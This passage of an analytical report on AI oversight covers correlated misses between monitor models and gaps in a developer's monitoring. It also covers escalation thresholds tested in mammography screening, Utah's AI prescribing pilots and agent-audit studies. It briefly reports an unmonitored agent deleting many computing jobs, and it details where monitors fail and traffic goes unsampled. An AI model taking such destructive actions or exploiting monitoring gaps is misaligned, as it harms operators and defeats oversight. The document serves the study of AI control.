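The obvious repair for a missed danger is another monitor that also reads the actions the first one passed. Suppose two monitors read everything and each misses a share $m$ of dangerous actions. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones, both miss the same action with probability

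$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

Escalating every case that either monitor flags therefore adds $(1-\rho)\,m(1-m)$ to the share caught by one monitor alone. In the table, each monitor has a miss rate of 10%.

| Correlation between misses | Escalated if either monitor flags it | Escalated only if both flag it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 85.5% |
| 0.8 | 91.8% | 88.2% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |

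If two models tend to miss the same cases, a second opinion on the cases the first model passed loses most of its benefit. Shared misses do less damage when the second model has to confirm the first model's alarms, because it then overrules fewer correct ones. But if the models also share false alarms, the confirmation step removes fewer of the false alarms it was added to remove.

Several studies have found that language models share many errors, although none measures exactly what an operator needs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one leaderboard's multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company. They were also more similar between more accurate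 models, even from different companies, so pairing the two best models available may not solve the problem.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even higher figure, 87%, for questions about Colombian law. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but 15 attempts at a multiple-choice question will often include the right answer, and the vote provided no way to tell which model was right.

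These percentages don't carry over directly to monitors, because two monitors that both miss a dangerous action necessarily give the same wrong answer, that it is safe. The more relevant measure is how often they are wrong about the same actions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring this by comparing the size and direction of errors on 568 forecasting questions. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If monitors' misses were as strongly correlated as the models' errors, adding a second monitor would raise the catch rate from 90% to about 92%. However, forecasting is a different task from monitoring, and GPT-4o is an old model.

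A person may also miss what the first check misses. In Anthropic's test, people caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

A second monitor also adds to the reviewer's workload. In the example of 10,000 daily actions with ten dangerous ones, a second monitor as accurate as the first, with independent errors, would escalate 0.9 more dangerous actions a day and about 99 more harmless ones. That would nearly double a queue that already fills the reviewer's day. If the two monitors' errors had a correlation of 0.5, for both kinds of error, both increases would halve.

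### What outsiders can learn about a first check

Developers know much more than anyone else about how well their monitors work, so even brief outside reviews are valuable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's best guess that this rating was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because of the company's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

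Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Readers cannot examine the withheld examples, which is reasonable because a public list of gaps would help anyone trying to exploit them. But it means people outside the company should treat a published description of its monitoring as possibly too favourable.

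Some gaps in Anthropic's monitoring are public. According to the blogger's post, the monitors read 25% of the most consequential actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic. The post says the security incidents happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, a run with 100 harmful requests has an 18% chance of having any of them read. In another case, an agent outside the monitoring deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff found out from the damage. Anthropic thinks the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

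### Lists, different monitors and audits

A fixed list of actions that always go to a person is the most direct answer to misjudged stakes, because it doesn't depend on a model's estimate. Suppose half of dangerous actions are on the list and the monitor escalates 83% of the rest, which would match auto mode's 17% miss rate. The share reaching a person would rise from 83% to 91.5%. A list also settles some disagreements in advance. Jarmak would let an agent earn more freedom one type of action at a time, but some actions would always need approval.

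The list has to be short, or harmless actions of the listed types will fill the queue. It also needs cumulative limits to catch actions that are split into smaller ones. It cannot catch dangers nobody thought to list. It works best when its entries describe things software can observe directly. For example, a rule that stopped any connection from a supposedly isolated exercise to a public network address would have applied in all of Anthropic's incidents, regardless of how the model interpreted its surroundings.

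Monitors of different kinds are likely to work better than several similar ones. In Anthropic's tests, the monitors that relied on written reasoning missed a case that other monitors caught. Three incidents are too few to estimate a correlation, but they fit the broader evidence that using a model from a different company does not remove shared errors. An operator would probably gain more by giving the second monitor different evidence, such as commands and network records without the agent's explanations.

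Random audits of what passed can reveal misses that all the monitors share, provided the reviewer is a person, or at least something without the same blind spot. Planted cases more quickly expose a check that has stopped working altogether. For almost a year, Anthropic's filters for dangerous biological requests were off for contractors who rated its models' answers, and the same setting switched off the record of what the filters would have flagged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company as seeing "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Sending one planted request a day through the contractors' system would have exposed the fault within a day.

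## Where escalation thresholds have been set and tested

A planted request can show that a check is running, but finding out whether its threshold is in the right place requires acting on a fixed threshold and counting the harm among both the cases it escalated and the cases it didn't. Medicine has done this more thoroughly than AI oversight has.

### One radiologist or two

In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could be used to select which mammograms needed the second reader. The system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Those that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The system also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

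Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to standard double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, including the number of interval cancers in each group. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Some of them develop after the mammogram, so not all are misses (Science Media Centre Spain, *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*, 2026).

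| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The figures for cancers found at screening come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper that also reports a 44% fall in radiologists' reading workload. If workload means the number of readings, each mammogram was read about 1.12 times on average instead of twice, so a second radiologist read roughly 12% of mammograms.

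The researchers decided before the trial to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported reading therefore met this threshold, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

The rise in the share of cancers found is statistically clearer, though it needs some care. That share is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the same number plus the interval cancers. For the AI-supported group,

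$$\frac{6.4}{6.4+1.55}\approx 80.5\%$$

If this group had had as many interval cancers as the other, the share would still have been 78%. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers might never have harmed anyone. According to the position paper, a real benefit is more likely, because most of them were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

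The researchers also checked the results partway through. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The difference could have been due to chance, but the result was enough to show that detection had not fallen. An operator who reduces human review could plan a similar safety check before the full results are in.

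### Why a trial is stronger than a comparison of classifiers

Before the trial, *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021) used an AI system to score the earlier mammograms of 429 women later diagnosed with interval cancer. Every woman in the study had cancer, so it could not show how many healthy women would get high scores. It also could not show how radiologists would use the scores in ordinary work, where they might dismiss a correct warning or read a low-scoring image too quickly.

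MASAI measured the whole procedure, including how the radiologists reacted. Random assignment made its two groups similar, whereas users in Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with auto mode chose which one to use. MASAI also followed up women regardless of their score, so a cancer that the software had rated low-risk could still count against it.

However, the trial tested only one threshold, in combination with the software's help in reading images. Its results cannot show whether also sending scores of 9 to two readers would have been better, or how much of the benefit came from the threshold.

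A software update can also change the effect of a threshold. In a retrospective study of Norwegian screening, the version of the software used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, while a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Under the same rule, the share of these cancers going to a single reader would fall from 12.9% to 6.5%. But both versions gave a score of 10 to only about 45% of interval cancers. An operator who updates a monitor should therefore measure the effect on the cases people tend to miss, as well as on those they already find.

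Another Swedish threshold controls access to a scarcer check, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). MRI can find cancers that a mammogram misses, but the scanners are expensive and trained staff are scarce. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a randomised trial for women whose mammograms had been read as clear but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. Half of the participants were assigned to an MRI scan, and the main outcome is how many women in each group have advanced breast cancer within 27 months. The scans check cases that the first reading passed, and in AI oversight a monitor's misses would also be among the cases it passed.

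### What screening has that AI agents lack

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every woman's mammogram. The trial tested removing the second reader, whereas most proposals for AI agents would remove the only human reviewer. The MASAI results support giving low-scoring cases less human attention, but they are not evidence that such cases need none.

Mistakes in cancer screening are also unusually easy to discover, because many missed cancers cause symptoms and a biopsy can then show whether cancer is present. By contrast, a company may never find out that an agent sent customer data to the wrong server. An agent's behaviour can also change with every new model, tool or kind of request, whereas a tumour doesn't adapt to the screening threshold.

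Harm in screening is also spread over many separate people, so an average over 50,000 women is a sensible measure. In AI oversight, one deleted database could outweigh 50,000 successful tasks. If a type of harm occurred once in 100,000 actions, a trial as large as MASAI would produce about one case in both groups combined, too few to compare them.

### Utah's staged review of AI prescriptions

A pilot in Utah reduces human review in stages as cases accumulate. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. The patient answers a questionnaire and scans her face with a phone, and the AI produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out three stages:

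1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before it reaches the patient.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect.

The pilot begins with a gate, moves to a full audit, and ends with a partial audit combined with checks on suspicious cases. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. The pilot advances to the next stage only if the AI agrees with the physicians in 95% of cases and causes no serious adverse events, and the state approves in writing.

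The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets a 12-month pilot and requires the written agreement of all parties to change its safety protocol. It also bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm from the AI's outputs, which gives the company a financial reason to count the patient's losses when it decides how much review to pay for.

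The table uses the rule of three to give 95% limits on the error rate after a run with no errors, such as 100 or 500 good results. It includes Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the pilot's first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards.

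| Cases reviewed without finding an error | Highest plausible error rate | The same, if physicians recognise only half of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3% | 6% |
| 250 (Doctronic, first stage) | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 500 (Nolla, first two stages) | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, first two stages) | 0.24% | 0.48% |

For mild harms, these limits may be good enough. A wrong acne treatment might irritate the skin for a week, but the patient can stop using it, and an error rate of 0.6% means at most six such cases per 1,000 patients. Nolla describes acne as low-risk, which makes it a reasonable place to start.

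For grave harms, the same evidence is very weak. If a treatment caused a life-threatening reaction in one patient in 10,000, there would be a 95% chance of seeing none among 500 patients, so seeing none would be very likely whether or not the danger existed. Ruling out a rate that high would take about 30,000 cases without a reaction. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, urged caution even about Doctronic's refills, which may look like a modest step.

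Nolla's 95% target is also less strict than requiring no disagreements. If physicians disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions, the AI passes, but the true disagreement rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. An AI that disagreed with physicians 8% of the time would have an 18% chance of meeting the target in a batch of 100. How much this matters depends on the type of disagreement, since two good physicians might choose different creams for the same patient.

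In the first stage, physicians can stop a dangerous prescription before the patient receives it, so meeting the requirement for zero serious adverse events is weaker evidence of the AI's safety than it seems. This is another instance of Azevedo's masking problem. A better measure of the AI alone is the number of prescriptions the physicians would have stopped, with each graded by the harm it could have done.

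In the third stage, a 10% random sample catches one in ten errors at best. On average, the AI would make ten errors before one was sampled, unless a side effect revealed one sooner.

Utah may soon define these kinds of review in law. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), draft legislation from November would count a review as meaningful only if a licensed clinician assesses the AI's output for that particular patient before the patient receives it. Only the first stage of Nolla's pilot would meet that definition. The state is still taking comments on the draft.

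### Choosing a threshold on one set of cases and testing it on another

Utah's pilot fixes the number of cases in each stage but doesn't search for the best threshold. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched for one in *READY or Not*, for AI agents that audit patient records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The agent answered yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and stated its confidence. Answers with confidence below a threshold went to a person.

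The researchers, most of them at the company Scale AI, tested 16 systems on 750 cases. They split the cases at random into two halves of 375, chose each system's threshold on the first half, and tested it unchanged on the second. Testing on separate cases matters because the threshold that looks best on one set has usually benefited from luck that doesn't carry over to new cases.

If the agent handles a share $c$ of cases alone and gets a share $a$ of those right, and reviewers get a share $h$ of the rest right, the overall share of correct answers is

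$$R = ca + (1-c)h$$

Chatrath and colleagues wanted $R$ to be at least 76%. They chose the threshold that needed the fewest reviews while reaching 81% on the first half, leaving a five-point margin for chance variation. A threshold qualified only if the lower 95% confidence limit for $R$ on the second half was at least 76%. Across a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds chosen with this margin qualified, compared with 46% of those chosen without it.

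At the 76% target, 15 of the 16 systems qualified. These six show how much they differed.

| System | Right without review (first half) | Share sent to people | Estimated $R$ (second half) | Lower limit | Lowest $h$ at which it qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | 66% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 81% |
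| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90% | 90% | 76% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | None |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human reviews. Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its errors, so the answers it did not escalate were right about 84% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. An operator who chooses an agent by accuracy alone can therefore need much more human review.

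GLM-5.2 failed because its threshold sent too few cases to people. Its estimate of 76.2% was just above the target, but the lower limit was well below it. Better reviewers would not have changed the result, since even perfect answers on the 10.9% of cases they saw would have added only about one point. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five distinct confidence values, which left few possible thresholds. The only one that reached 81% on the first half sent every case to a person, so the model technically qualified but saved no human work.

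The results depend heavily on Chatrath and colleagues' assumption that human reviewers would get 90% of escalated cases right. Nobody reviewed those cases in the study. If the true figure were 80%, three of the 15 systems would no longer qualify, and at 70%, only three would still qualify. Escalated cases are likely to be the harder ones, so an operator should measure the reviewers' accuracy, $h$, on those cases before relying on a threshold.

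The study also counted every wrong answer equally, although the method allows for a separate limit on severe errors. That limit could not be strict with 375 test cases, because even if none contained a severe error, the true rate could be as high as 0.8%.

### Confident answers with high stakes

If escalation depends only on confidence, a confident agent can proceed even when the stakes are high. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built a medical system that also accounts for risk. Its language-model agents work in three tiers, in roles such as nurse, physician and specialist. Each agent rates the risk of a case as low, medium, high or critical, states its confidence, and can recommend passing the case up. The next tier can accept the case or send it back with comments.

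The system often escalated cases to a person even when its agents were confident. Most of the cases it escalated with confidence above 0.90 were ones it had rated as high or critical risk. The $c/(dL)$ rule also supports escalation when an error is unlikely but would have very serious consequences.

The system outperformed competing systems on four of five medical safety benchmarks. In a separate study of triage (deciding how urgently patients need care), feedback from clinicians raised its accuracy from 40% to 60%.

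These results support using risk as well as confidence, but not any particular threshold. The agents decided case by case whether to escalate, with no fixed cutoff that an operator could test. A higher tier could also send back a case that the lower tier had been right to escalate.

### Setting, testing and moving a threshold

These examples suggest how an operator could set thresholds for an agent that issues refunds. Suppose a wrong refund costs \$200 on average, and a review costs \$5 and catches half of errors. Under the $c/(dL)$ rule, the operator would review any refund with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. Actions with very different stakes should have separate thresholds, as the medical system's risk ratings suggest.

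She then needs the monitor score that corresponds to this threshold. She can take 2,000 past refunds whose outcomes she knows, use half of them to choose a score with some margin, and then fix it. Suppose she wants fewer than 1% of unreviewed refunds to be wrong, and 800 of the other 1,000 refunds score below it and go unreviewed. She can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1% if three of the 800 were wrong, but not if four were. In that case, she should not adjust the score and test it again on the same refunds. Chatrath and colleagues require a new set of cases after any such change.

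The operator can next apply the threshold to real work while people still approve everything, as in the first stage of Nolla's pilot. She can record what the threshold would have let through, and plant wrong refunds to measure how many her reviewers catch. If the results are good, she can move to reviewing every refund after it is issued, and then to reviewing only a random sample.

An operator should fix the size of each stage in advance, because one who keeps trying until a batch looks good will eventually loosen the review of almost any agent. For example, an AI with an 8% disagreement rate has an 18% chance of reaching 95% agreement in a single batch of 100 cases, but a 63% chance of reaching it in at least one of five batches.

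Rules for tightening review should be just as definite. A serious error, a run of missed planted cases or a rise in complaints could automatically return the agent to full review. A change to the agent, its tools or its work could do the same, since Chatrath and colleagues treat a qualification as valid only for the version and kind of case they tested. If only the cost of review changes, the operator can recalculate the threshold from existing records.

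The evidence for these steps is uneven. Held-out testing is well supported for common errors, and MASAI shows that a trial can measure how a threshold affects real outcomes. But MASAI kept its threshold fixed, and Chatrath and colleagues tested theirs on stored cases, so neither tested a rule for loosening or tightening review over time. Utah's pilot uses rules for loosening review, but it began only in October 2026 and has no comparison group.

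Neither a held-out test nor a clean run can provide enough evidence about rare catastrophic errors. To show that an agent wrongly deletes a company's records less than once in a million actions, an operator would need to review about three million actions and find no wrongful deletions. At 100 reviews a day, that would take 82 years, and the agent would have changed long before then.

An overseer could count near misses, such as deletions that a reviewer stopped, instead of disasters. Near misses are more common, so a trend would show up sooner. If one action in 1,000 is a near miss, and one near miss in 100 would become a disaster without review, then the disaster rate without review is one in 100,000 actions. However, the second figure is a guess until disasters have happened, so the estimate is no more reliable than that guess.
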